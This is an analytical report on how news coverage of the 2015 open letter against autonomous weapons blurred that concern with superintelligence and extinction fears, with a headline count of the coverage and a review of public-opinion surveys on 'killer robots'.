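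News reports put famous names first much more often than they misdescribed the letter, and they did so accurately, since Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had all signed it. Lillington remarked that Musk and Hawking were "already known to be concerned about artificial intelligence" and that their presence guaranteed coverage. A reader who knew Hawking's view that AI could end the human race, and then saw his name in a headline about killer robots, could easily assume that he was expressing the same worry. Most readers would not have made that connection from Russell's name.

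The Guardian headlined Samuel Gibbs's report "Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons". Without "warfare", the headline would have meant that the three men wanted a ban on AI itself. An early version may have lacked the word, since the report's web address contains "ban-ai-autonomous-weapons" and some people reposted the story with the broader wording. The address is weak evidence, though, because web addresses usually leave out words, and this one also omits "urge", "on" and "and". Pioneer News did present the campaign as opposed to AI in general, with the headline "International panel launch anti-AI campaign". Its web address was more precise than its headline, with "anti-ai-malitia-campaign", where "malitia" was presumably meant to be "militia".

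### Pictures and captions

In the films, the Terminator is an autonomous weapon that identifies its target and needs no further instructions to kill. But Skynet, the AI that sends it, has turned on its makers. A still from one of the films can therefore illustrate either concern, and the caption can determine which one a reader thinks of.

AFP's story *No sci-fi joke* (2015) uses the Terminator to illustrate both autonomous weapons and human extinction. In the text, AFP writes that the film made "an automated killing machine" famous and that, according to the scientists, such a machine is moving from fiction to reality. This is a loose paraphrase, since the signatories named no films, but it does concern weapons. According to the caption under the film still, as the science site Phys.org ran it, the *Terminator* films popularised "the idea that AI and killer robots could lead to the end of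 humans". That idea is in neither the letter nor AFP's account of it. In another caption, under a portrait of Hawking, readers are told that he "has previously warned that AI is a threat to mankind". Someone who saw only those two pictures and their captions would have concluded that Hawking was warning about human extinction again.

The same page had a photograph of a real weapon, a South Korean sentry robot pointing its machine gun at a pretend intruder in a 2006 test. It would have made a good main picture for a story on the letter. Editors who took AFP's text could choose their own illustrations, and Inquirer's *No sci-fi joke* (2015), published in the Philippines, used a picture of the mock robot from the Campaign's launch. The robot looks like a toy, but the caption correctly describes the weapons as able to select and attack targets without human intervention. The two sites' text was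 almost identical, but their pictures gave readers quite different ideas of the danger. The Christian Science Monitor's picture, which suited neither concern, showed the head of the Japanese company SoftBank talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot designed to live with people.

Gizmodo's article is a clearer example, because little in it except the picture concerns superintelligence. George Dvorsky wrote it for io9, Gizmodo's science and science-fiction section. He described the demand for a ban, quoted the letter's longest paragraph and explained that FLI wanted researchers to stay out of weapons work. The picture at the top came from *Terminator Genisys*, released that summer. Dvorsky is unlikely to have confused the two concerns, because he is listed as a signatory of the January letter. He mentioned that letter in his final paragraph as a warning about "AI risks" and did not suggest that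 it was about weapons. Either he or an editor must have thought the picture an obvious choice for any story on dangerous AI.

### Old warnings in new reports

When a report uses a still from a film, readers have to connect autonomous weapons with superintelligence themselves. An old quotation seems to be evidence of that connection, because the speaker really did say the words.

The BBC could quote from its own interview with Hawking in December 2014, reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Asked about an upgrade to the system he used to communicate, Hawking argued that a machine able to match or surpass humans would keep redesigning itself, and that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

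Seven months later, BBC's *Killer robots* reported the July letter and repeated only the second half of that argument. It left out the sentence about a machine redesigning itself, and an editor inserted "with artificial intelligence" in square brackets after "couldn't compete". Hawking had been talking in 2014 about a machine that had already overtaken us, but the shortened quotation, halfway through an article about armed AI, made him seem to say that humans could not compete with AI in general. The caption under his photograph said that he had warned about "the dangers of artificial intelligence", which was true of both the interview and the letter, so it did not help readers tell the two warnings apart.

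The BBC then presented a video by Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft, as a reply to Hawking. The passage opens with "But Eric Horvitz" and notes that he had signed the weapons letter and was now defending other AI research. The "but" makes sense only if one expects a person who opposes AI weapons to be pessimistic about AI as a whole. The signatories had taken the same position as Horvitz when they wrote that AI had great potential to benefit humanity.

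News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, has copies of the article's early versions, which show that the BBC included the Hawking quotation from the start. The first two versions, about two hours apart, did not include Horvitz's video question about whether machines might one day outsmart people and be impossible to switch off. The BBC had added it by the final version, which moved the middle of the article further towards superintelligence. The article ended by returning to weapons, with a statement from the British Ministry of Defence that a "man in the loop" always controlled its systems.

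The BBC put Hawking's words in a new context but did not claim that he had been talking about weapons. Dellinger did make that claim in the Daily Dot, in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk are worried about weapons*. He summarised the letter well, including the exception for remotely piloted drones, but ended by saying that Hawking and Musk had been "particularly vocal in their opposition to weaponized AI in the past". As examples, he cited Hawking's prediction about the end of humanity, Musk's gift of $10 million for research on AI safety, and Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Neither remark was about weapons. The gift had a slight connection, since one of the projects that FLI funded with it was about lethal autonomous weapons, but Musk had given the money to keep AI beneficial in general. Of the reports considered here, Dellinger's contains the plainest factual error about the two men,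 because it presents their well-known fear of superintelligence as a record of campaigning on weapons.

The mixing also affected how critics answered the letter. AFP asked Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, whether the worries were justified. Rodriguez said that Hawking believed we were "closing in on the Apocalypse with robots" and that AI would end up competing with human intelligence. "But the fact is that we are far from making killer military robots", he added. The remark about military robots is an objection to the letter, whose signatories expected the weapons within years, but the rest of his answer is about Hawking's view of superintelligence, which was not in the letter. AFP printed both under the subheading "Threat or not?", which made the dispute seem to be over whether AI was dangerous, when the letter was about whether governments should ban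 a type of weapon.

Under the same subheading, AFP described Toby Walsh as "a touch more moderate" than the signatories because he had said all technologies could do good or harm. Walsh had signed the letter himself and helped to launch it. He made the remark in an article for The Conversation that supported the ban.

### Toby Walsh makes the same connection

That article suggests that journalists' failure to understand the letter was not the only cause of the mixing. Its paragraph about the warnings by Musk, Hawking and Wozniak, which includes a joke about robots keeping humans as pets, comes between the list of famous signatories and the call for the United Nations to support a ban. The wording gives no sign that the earlier warnings were about something other than autonomous weapons.

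Walsh may have wanted to remind readers who these people were and why their names mattered. He printed the complete letter at the end, so readers could check what it said, and the rest of his argument is about weapons: the arms race, the precedent of blinding lasers, and the limited means of terrorists. But he also wrote that the subject would have "a vicious impact on the whole of mankind" and that a ban would secure "a safe future for us all". Such language would fit an existential risk, although the letter had not claimed that the weapons might cause human extinction.

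Shandrow (2015), in *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn That AI Military Robots Could Ignite*, gave similar background in the magazine Entrepreneur on 27 July, noting that Hawking and Musk had signed a "similar" document in January about avoiding AI's "dystopic potential pitfalls". The phrase "potential pitfalls" comes from the January letter, but she added "dystopic". She then told the same story about Wozniak, who had got over his fear of being replaced by robots and thought that humans would make great pets for them when they took over. She had opened the article by asking readers to imagine robots deciding "who to kill, when and why". The armed quadcopter in the autonomous weapons letter does not decide why to kill, because the people who launch it choose the criteria in advance.

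Shandrow and Walsh both wrote at the very start of the coverage, and there is no sign that either copied the other. They could easily have chosen the same recent anecdote independently when introducing Wozniak in July 2015. A reporter with only a few lines to explain who a famous person is will naturally use that person's best-known remark on AI. Background paragraphs like these probably result more from that routine than from any theory about AI.

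### Reports that kept the concerns apart

NPR's evening news programme opened with a film plot and contrasted it with the researchers' warning. "Man creates a machine that can think on its own", said the host, Audie Cornish, in WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter* (2015). "Machine turns on man." She then told listeners that more than a thousand researchers and specialists were warning of "a much more likely problem", countries turning the technology into weapons. Her first question to Russell, less than a minute into the report, was how these weapons differed from drones.

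NPR itself judged an arms race "much more likely" than a machine turning on people. The letter's signatories had not compared the two probabilities, and Musk, who thought AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, might well have objected. NPR's contrast made the letter clearer but attributed to its signatories a view on superintelligence that the letter did not contain.

NPR's written report, carried by GBH, deals only with weapons until near the end, where it describes the January letter as a "similar letter" that had raised the same concerns in milder terms. This is mostly wrong, because the January letter was a call for research. However, the attached research agenda did cover autonomous weapons, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had pointed out in January. NPR quoted the January letter twice, once on AI's "great potential" and once on eradicating disease and poverty,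 so the report gave readers no reason to connect the letter with human extinction.

Film references could also help to keep the two concerns separate. Martindale opened his Digital Trends article, *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak call for autonomous weapon ban*, with *The Matrix*, in which people fight machines for survival, and said that an arms race among nations might come before any such future. He then made a useful correction, telling readers that the weapons would not look like film robots and citing the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who had told CNET that they would look like tanks, ships and jet fighters. Martindale still treated the war with the machines as a "possible future", at a later stage of the same development.

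Daniela Hernandez drew the distinction most directly, in *Very smart people are freaking out about autonomous killer robots*, an article she wrote for Fusion that is now on Splinter. She called the heated debate about whether robots would "eventually decide to take us out" hypothetical, but described autonomous weapons as "a very real, immediate threat". She also traced the letter's wording to Russell's article in *Nature*, which few other reporters did. To explain the risk of error, she used an example from that month, when Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. She wrote that nobody died because of that mistake, but that people could die because of a similar one in a war.

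But Hernandez also treated the two subjects as parts of one debate, which she said "doesn't need to be limited to a hypothetical future". She then turned to Musk's gift to FLI, which had distributed millions of dollars in grants on 1 July. One grant funded a project on lethal autonomous weapons, and another funded Russell's work on "value alignment", the attempt to give machines goals that match what people want. The largest grant went to Bostrom for a centre on the long-term effects of AI that exceeds human abilities.

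All of this was relevant to who stood behind the letter, and FLI's projects were indeed linked. But Hernandez did not say which grants concerned the hypothetical threat and which the immediate one, so the distinction she had drawn in her first paragraph was no longer clear by the middle of the article. AP avoided the problem by leaving out superintelligence, the old warnings and the January letter, but its readers learn very little about why Musk and Hawking would have signed.

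### The techniques

These reports joined the two concerns in six ways, and only some of them required anyone to write something untrue.

| Technique | Example | Was anything misstated? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Live Science, "Before They Take Over" | Yes: the letter has no takeover in it |
| Picture | The *Terminator* still and caption on *No sci-fi joke* | No, but the caption is about human extinction |
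| Altered quotation | Newcomb, "weapons with a mind of their own" | Yes: the letter's subject was an arms race |
| Recycled quotation | BBC, Hawking's interview of 2014 | No, but the cut removed what he was talking about |
| Choice of names | The Mirror, "Stephen Hawking claims" | Partly: he had signed the letter, with thousands of others |
| Background paragraph | Walsh in The Conversation | No: the warnings were real but had another subject |

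## How common the mixing was in the coverage

The best record of the coverage is a list of 1,821 articles from 10 July to 25 August 2015, which Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, compiled for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. About one in ten headlines on first-day English-language reports about the letter referred to a film, the end of humanity or a takeover by machines. More than half used plain wording about weapons.

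### What is on the list

Pattillo found articles in 41 languages. About a third, 594, are in English, followed by Spanish with 326, French with 180, Russian with 152 and Chinese with 123. He did not explain how he searched, and he included many articles that had little to do with the letter. The English articles include one about using AI to study Islamic State's tactics and another on why brands will soon need an AI strategy. One Czech headline is about David Cameron and possible British military action in Syria and Libya. A Chinese article about what will happen if AI surpasses humans has a web address dated 21 July, a week before the letter's launch.

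The Campaign described all 1,821 articles as "generated by" the researchers' call for a ban. That credits the call with too many of them, though most of the English headlines are clearly about the letter. The list is still the best starting point because it includes local newspapers and small websites as well as famous outlets, and because Pattillo had no obvious reason to prefer articles that mixed the two concerns.

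### A few texts in many outlets

The total of 594 includes a syndicated story once for every outlet that ran it. The AP story appears in about 85 outlets, a CNNMoney story in nearly 60 and the AFP story in just over 50. Together, these three stories account for about a third of the English total.

This copying spread the mixing only when an outlet bought a story that contained it. AP's story, which discussed only weapons, had the widest circulation of the three. AFP's, which mentioned the Terminator, reached readers from Kenya to the Philippines. One agency reporter's wording could therefore affect the coverage more than dozens of decisions at individual newspapers.

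When stories were republished, their headlines were less predictable than their texts, because local editors could write their own headlines. The Campaign lists five public radio stations as having republished NPR's story on an "autonomous weapons" arms race. But all five web addresses contain the words "killer robots could destroy humanity", the title of WBUR's interview with Toby Walsh. Pattillo seems to have listed copies of the more alarming WBUR interview under NPR's more accurate headline.

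### A count of headlines from 27 July

The following count is this report's own and covers every English entry dated 27 July 2015, the day the embargo ended, including one that Pattillo misdated to 2014. There are 69 entries. Three of them are the same ABC News report, two are the same story on Tech Insider and Business Insider, and two are a Quartz story that Defense One also ran. Counting each of these stories once, under the headline listed first, leaves 65.

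Each headline went into one group. Stories about Hawking's question session on Reddit were separated first because they were not reports on the letter. Of the rest, headlines that mentioned the destruction of humanity or a takeover by machines formed one group. Next came headlines with a film reference, then those with "killer robots" or "killer AI". The rest counted as plain.

| Group | Headlines | Two examples |
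|---|---|---|
| Plain weapons wording | 34 | Time, "Call for Ban on AI Weapons"; CNBC, "warn of 'inevitable' AI arms race" |
| "Killer robots" or "killer AI" | 20 | NBC News, "Call for Ban on Killer Robots"; Popular Mechanics, "Do We Need To Ban Killer AI?" |
| Film reference | 3 | BuzzFeed, "Want To Save Us From The Terminators"; HotHardware, "Fight Against Skynet" |
| End of humanity or machine takeover | 3 | The Register, "ROBOTS will KILL US ALL"; CBS San Francisco, "Killer Robots Could Destroy Humanity As We Know It" |
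| Hawking's Reddit session | 5 | CNNMoney, "Stephen Hawking debates AI on Reddit AMA"; Zee News, "Stephen Hawking to answer your queries directly on Reddit!" |

Excluding the Reddit stories, 60 headlines were about the letter. Of these, 34 (57%) were plain, 20 (33%) used "killer robots" or "killer AI", and six (10%) referred to a film, the end of humanity or a takeover. The third headline in the takeover group is the Live Science headline that Karlin Lillington criticised. The third film reference is TechRadar's "Rise of the machines", though the article itself describes an AI arms race quite accurately.

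Some of these classifications are debatable. Science Recorder's "Ban killer robots before they kill us" and ABC's "Save World From Killer Robots" are in the killer-robots group, but both could refer to humanity as a whole. Moving them would raise the share from 10% to 13%. Pioneer News's "anti-AI campaign" fits none of the groups and is among the plain headlines by default. The capital letters in The Register's headline look more like a joke than a prediction.

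The phrase "killer robots" makes a much larger difference to the count. If the phrase by itself brings superintelligence to mind, 26 of the 60 headlines, or 43%, count as mixing. But NBC's headline, which calls for a ban on killer robots, fairly summarizes the letter for anyone who knows how the Campaign uses the phrase. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often headlines brought in superintelligence, although it doesn't account for readers who took "killer robots" to mean the Terminator.

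Famous names appeared in far more headlines than references to films or extinction did. Musk or Hawking appears in 47 of the 60 headlines, and Stuart Russell in none. If readers confused the two concerns on the first day, they had many more opportunities to do so from the names in headlines than from mentions of Skynet.

The first day does not seem to have been unusual. More than 100 English entries are dated 28 July, and a quicker look through them finds at least nine more headlines that belong in the film or end-of-humanity groups, again roughly one in ten. The Daily Star had the starkest, "Human race could be wiped out by killer robots, warns Stephen Hawking". In Australia, 9News had "Human race will be threatened by killer robots".

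English coverage may not be typical, however. Of the 26 Arabic headlines on the list, seven say that robots could cause human extinction, and most attribute the claim to Hawking. Their wording is so similar that they probably come from one or two original stories. Even so, someone reading about the letter in Arabic had a fair chance of seeing it presented as a warning about human extinction. Two-thirds of the articles on the list are not in English, so a proper count in Spanish, French or Russian could change the overall findings considerably.

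### What a headline count misses

Headlines are a poor guide to the articles' contents. Shandrow's report for Entrepreneur counts as plain, despite its story about robots keeping people as pets. Hernandez's article counts under "killer robots", although she distinguished the two concerns more clearly than most reporters did. The count also ignores pictures, so a plain headline would count as plain even above an image from *Terminator Genisys*.

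Errors of this kind run in both directions, but they probably do not cancel out, because superintelligence can also come up in an article's background paragraphs, old quotations and captions. The share of reports that mixed the concerns somewhere on the page is therefore likely to be higher than 10%, perhaps much higher. Estimating it would require reading a random sample of the articles with their original pictures, many of which have since disappeared from the web.

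Counting each story once also leaves out audience size. A headline in a small technology blog has the same weight in the table as one in The New York Times, which used "Military Robots". Even an exact count of what people saw would not show what they understood. Measuring that would take surveys and experiments on public opinion.

### Hawking's Reddit session

Some of the confusion came from a coincidence of timing. Around the time the letter was released, Hawking opened his first Reddit "AMA" ("ask me anything"), a session in which anyone could ask him questions about AI. Outlets began announcing it on 24 July, three days before they could report the letter.

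The Campaign's list includes these announcements as coverage of the letter. Four English entries, from Entrepreneur, CNET, Capital Wired and The Christian Science Monitor, are dated 24 or 25 July. In all, the list has 16 separate entries about the session, or nearly 40 articles counting copies. Most of the copies come from the Canadian newspaper group Postmedia, whose story ran in 19 papers on 27 July under the headline "Stephen Hawking warns against rise of AI machines". Its web address shows that it was about Hawking taking questions on Reddit, but anyone searching for mixed-up reports on the letter could easily mistake it for one.

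Readers could make the same mistake. On 27 July, Live Science published both a report on the letter and an article inviting people to ask Hawking about AI. Business Insider also covered both. The next day, The Sydney Morning Herald combined the two in a headline, "Stephen Hawking in Reddit AMA to promote call to ban killer robots".

The session also gave reporters a legitimate reason to mention Hawking's wider views on AI that week, and it may partly explain some of the background paragraphs about his 2014 warning. But reporters also brought up Musk's old remarks, and Musk had no such session. The coincidence can explain a few odd headlines and part of the attention to Hawking, but not the general habit of mixing the two subjects.

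### Arguments for and against a ban

Much of the coverage was serious debate about policy. The Campaign said that The Conversation, Defense One and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum each ran several articles for and against a ban. The Conversation published Walsh's article on 27 July and Jai Galliott's "Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them" three days later. At least six other outlets republished Galliott's piece. On 2 August, The Conversation published a third position from Sean Welsh, who urged AI researchers to engage with battlefield robots "head-on" rather than retreat from them.

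Defense One reported that American drone pilots were as sceptical of autonomy as Hawking and Musk, and the next day it published a commentary titled "Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots". On 3 August, Russell, Walsh and Max Tegmark replied in IEEE Spectrum to critics of the ban. The lawyer Michael Schmitt argued on the website Just Security that regulating the weapons might be smarter than banning them, and Jerry Kaplan asked in The New York Times what harm robot weapons would do.

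These headlines are about whether a ban would work, whether it would be wise and what to do instead. In two others, writers named both concerns without merging them. The Atlantic ran "Humans, Not Robots, Are the Real Reason Artificial Intelligence Is Scary", and IPWatchdog, a website on patent law, wrote of "fears of AI weaponry and superintelligence". Most of the arguments came after the first two days, and by then the number of new articles had fallen sharply. People who followed the subject into August could find a much better debate than those who saw only the first headlines.

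### Published content analyses

Researchers have since measured news about AI over longer periods, but their categories do not isolate coverage that mixed autonomous weapons with superintelligence. The largest study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It uses lists of search terms to identify four "frames", or recurring ways of presenting AI. It defines one of them, "Killer Robots", as a future in which lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human supervision.

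Imbrie and colleagues found the frame in 480 articles, about 0.4% of those that mentioned AI. Its share was highest in 2015, when it was almost as common as the "Competition" frame, which presents AI as a race between countries or companies. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. They noted that the peak coincided with extensive media work by the Campaign. Articles with this frame mentioned Musk more often than anyone else, which matches the headlines of 27 July.

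The search terms for "Killer Robots" weaken the peak as evidence about weapons coverage, because they included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" as well as "autonomous weapons" and "laws of war". An article about Bostrom's book or Hawking's BBC interview could therefore count as a killer-robots article without mentioning a weapon. So could a report on the January letter that described AI as a threat to humanity. Because the study's search terms combined the two concerns, its results cannot show how often journalists combined them.

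The July letter may also have raised the figures for a second frame, "Competition". Imbrie and colleagues identified this frame partly by looking for "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and many reporters repeated the letter's phrase "AI arms race". The frame's share of AI articles also peaked in 2015, though the researchers do not say how much of that came from reports on the letter.

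Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, used human readers instead of search terms to classify articles. They collected 2,485 articles mentioning artificial intelligence from five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, more than half of them from The New York Times. They sampled 399 of these, in proportion to each newspaper's output in each year. Three graduate students coded the sample for topics, risks and benefits. In an earlier trial on 40 articles, their agreement averaged 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

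Chuan and colleagues' categories come closer to the distinction between autonomous weapons and superintelligence, because they coded misuse of AI separately from threats to human existence and from AI as a "runaway train". Journalists discussed misuse in relatively specific terms but were vaguer about threats to human existence, runaway AI and unforeseeable risks. This would make sense if news articles usually mentioned superintelligence only in passing, although Chuan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

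The sample is too small to show much about July 2015. Science and technology was the main topic of 11 articles from that year, or 45.8%, so the sample includes only about 24 articles from the whole year. Chuan and colleagues did not report how often misuse and threats to existence appeared in the same article, which would measure the mixing. Threat as a topic peaked in 2018, not 2015, so the excitement over the letter had no obvious effect on coverage in these five newspapers.

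*The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its media problems* (Tschersich, 2018) coded newspaper articles to examine how the Campaign organised its message. Its two coding schemes drew partly on theories of how public awareness campaigns work and partly on earlier campaigns against harmful technologies. They were not designed to measure how often reporters confused the Campaign's message with a warning about superintelligence.

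## Whether the label and the film references changed public opinion

Survey researchers began testing the effect of the phrase "killer robots" two years before the July letter. They found that it made almost no difference to how many Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and that reminders of science fiction affected only its most enthusiastic viewers. However, the experiments measured opinions of the weapons and of a ban, but not what people thought the danger was. A reader could finish the Live Science article believing that Hawking feared a robot uprising without changing their opinion of a ban.

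### Carpenter's survey of 2013

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic appealed to the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war. Under the clause, where no specific rule applies, people are still protected by general principles, including "the requirements of the public conscience". The report argued that many people found the idea of machines killing without human supervision shocking, and that states should take this into account. Charli Carpenter, who wanted to check the claim about public feeling, noted in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that the evidence for it was anecdotal.

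Carpenter put the question to 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, which matched the sample to the population by characteristics such as age, income, region and party. Of these, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% of the whole sample who were strongly opposed. According to her *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), 10% were strongly in favour of the weapons, 16% were somewhat in favour and 18% were unsure. The new campaign for a ban had the support of 53% of the sample.

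Carpenter also tested the complaint that campaigners were frightening people with the name "killer robots". Half the respondents got a question about weapons in dry military language, while the other half got one about "lethal robots", which made the machines sound more like soldiers. A second question asked half of them about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and the other half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording barely changed the answers to either question, and the differences were within the margin of error. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

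With about 500 people per wording and opposition near 55%, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly six percentage points. The survey is therefore evidence against a large effect, but the name could still have shifted opposition by a few points in either direction. It could also have had opposite effects on different people. Karlin Lillington worried in 2015 that the name made people laugh at the subject, while the critics in 2013 thought it scared them. If both were partly right, overall opposition would hardly have changed.

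The respondents' own explanations tell us more about what they had in mind. Carpenter sorted an initial 500 comments and found that opponents' most common objection was that machines could not judge a situation as well as humans. Many also mentioned accountability, human empathy and the possibility of error. These are the arguments of *Losing Humanity* rather than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A significant number called the idea terrifying or repulsive, but this alone does not show what they feared.

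One person who was unsure about the weapons wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." The first sentence is about a weapon that makes mistakes, and the second could be about a ruthless weapon or about Skynet's war on humanity. Carpenter later listed robots going haywire among the worries that people had raised. Some respondents may not have distinguished a malfunctioning weapon from a superintelligence. The two are different, but a malfunctioning weapon is closer to a superintelligence than a weapon that obeys a warlord is.

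The 2013 survey also came too early to measure the effect of the coverage. Musk had not yet compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Hawking had not yet told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Respondents who read "killer robots" could have thought of films, but they could not have known of the warnings that reporters would later include in stories about the July letter.

### Asking about films first

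Carpenter (2013) doubted that films were the main source of opposition to autonomous weapons. She wrote in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that killer robots in American film and television were not always apocalyptic, so the interesting question was why the robot uprising in particular had entered politics. She suspected that people were already uneasy about the ethics of autonomous killing. On that view, people mention the Terminator because it expresses a worry they already have.

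She and Kevin Young, a fellow political scientist, tested the influence of films in an experiment published in International Studies Quarterly in 2018. According to their summary for Good Authority, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of successful films and television series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Those asked about the films first should have been more likely to connect the weapons with them.

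Young and Carpenter also retested the label and found that calling the weapons "killer robots" still did not increase opposition, even after they adjusted for other possible influences. Asking about films first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole either.

Young and Carpenter did find an effect among science fiction fans. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. They thought this limit might explain why so few people cited science fiction when asked to explain their fears in their own words.

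The question-order result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the link between being a fan and opposing the weapons. Fans might oppose the weapons for reasons unrelated to films, such as having read more about technology. But the order of the questions was random, so a stronger reaction among fans who saw the film questions first suggests that the reminder itself affected their answers. That result comes from a small part of a sample of 1,000, however, where chance differences are larger. Greater opposition also does not necessarily mean greater confusion, since a film could make a fan think harder about what an armed machine might do.

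Such fans may also have been unusually common among readers of some reports on the July letter. Gizmodo's article, which used a picture from *Terminator Genisys*, ran in a section devoted partly to science fiction. An effect that was small among Americans in general could therefore have been larger among that article's readers, although nobody has measured it.

The experiment tested only some of what the press did. Asking people whether they have seen *The Terminator* is a weaker suggestion than a caption saying that AI and killer robots could lead to the end of humans. More importantly, neither survey tested the effect of famous names or old quotations. Few of the headlines of 27 July referred to films, but most named Musk or Hawking. A warning from Hawking might persuade people whom a film would not, because he was a scientist speaking in earnest.

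### Horowitz's military scenarios

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied whether people's opinions changed when they learned how the weapons might be useful. He began his paper, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), with the July letter and introduced its signatories as "Scientists and business leaders, from Stephen Hawking to Elon Musk".

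Horowitz asked one group of Americans a question similar to Carpenter's, with no further context. Carpenter later reported the result as 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Other groups read scenarios in which the weapons would protect American troops, or in which they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so his percentages are less reliable estimates of national opinion than Carpenter's. This matters less for comparisons between his groups.

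Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition to autonomous weapons meant they violated the Martens Clause. Carpenter objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, and Horowitz replied there.

Carpenter objected mainly to Horowitz drawing legal conclusions from his survey results. She argued that the public conscience consists of what people think is moral, not what they think is expedient. Horowitz had asked people to consider short-term military necessity while ignoring civilian deaths and the risk that machines would gradually dehumanise war. In her words, he was asking them to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". She preferred to ask a neutral question and then invite people to explain their answers.

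Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had used favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed. If even those scenarios had failed to win support, that would have been strong evidence of settled opposition. He also doubted that neutral questions were as neutral as they looked, because somebody who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, whatever they think of autonomy. Most people know little about the subject, so they may have no real opinion until a politician, officer or campaigner gives them a reason to form one.

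Carpenter has the better argument about the Martens Clause, because someone can accept a weapon to save their own side's soldiers and still think it wrong. But Horowitz's approach is more useful for judging the effect of news reports, because readers always encounter autonomous weapons in some context. If a sentence about protecting troops can change people's answers, a paragraph about machines ending humanity might change them too.

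Carpenter came close to describing that experiment when she wrote that Horowitz would have protested if she had first presented people with weapons that went haywire, turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. She meant this as an example of unfair questioning, but a film still and an old warning about superintelligence can suggest weapons that turn on their masters to a newspaper reader. Horowitz did not include any such scenario.

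His results may not apply outside the United States. Almost all the earlier experiments used American respondents, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary of a more recent cross-national experiment. The earlier experiments also often described the targets as terrorists, which may have made the weapons seem more acceptable.

Ordinary polls cover more countries. In December 2018, Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% were opposed and 22% in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the poll, but the figures are consistent with Carpenter's finding that opponents clearly outnumber supporters. They cannot show whether the coverage of July 2015 increased opposition. Measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question shortly before and after the letter,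 but the surveys by Carpenter, Horowitz and Ipsos used different questions and dissimilar samples.

### A survey that asks about both concerns

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey in which the same people answered questions about autonomous weapons and about AI as a threat to humanity, so its results come closer to showing whether people confuse the two. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

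Three statements were about lethal autonomy: that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical standards, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Four others were about the risks of AI in general. One was that "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity", and the rest were about unemployment, losing control over our lives and voter manipulation. A separate question was about how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defence system to detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention.

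| Country | Machines should never decide life and death without human control | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | An autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 5.59 | 4.31 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 5.60 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 5.65 | 4.42 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 5.03 | 4.15 |
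| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.89 | 4.98 |

Both concerns are widespread, but people in countries with more of one do not always have more of the other. Germans objected to lethal autonomous weapons more than Americans did, but worried less about an existential threat from AI. Translation may explain part of the difference in worry. The German wording was that uncontrolled AI "will" be an existential threat, where the English used "could", and fewer people are likely to agree with the stronger statement.

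Individuals' answers are better evidence. Jungherr and colleagues used a statistical model to see which attitudes were associated with accepting the autonomous defence system, holding the others constant. People who scored one standard deviation higher on opposition to lethal autonomy rated the system 0.17 points less appropriate, but those who scored one standard deviation higher on concern about the general risks of AI rated it 0.19 points *more* appropriate. If the public had merged the two concerns into a single fear of dangerous machines, both should have lowered support.

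Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to do so. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own country to have it before its enemies do. Or these people may see AI as important, in both good and bad ways. The survey data can't show which explanation is right, because the survey recorded each person's attitudes only once.

The main model also sets a rough upper limit on how closely the two concerns can be related. All the other attitudes and characteristics in it together account for only about 15% of the variation in people's AI risk scores (calculated from a variance inflation factor of 1.18, a standard measure of how far predictors overlap). The correlation between that score and opposition to lethal autonomy can therefore be no more than about 0.4, where 1 would mean that they always rose together, so many people must hold one concern strongly and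 the other weakly.

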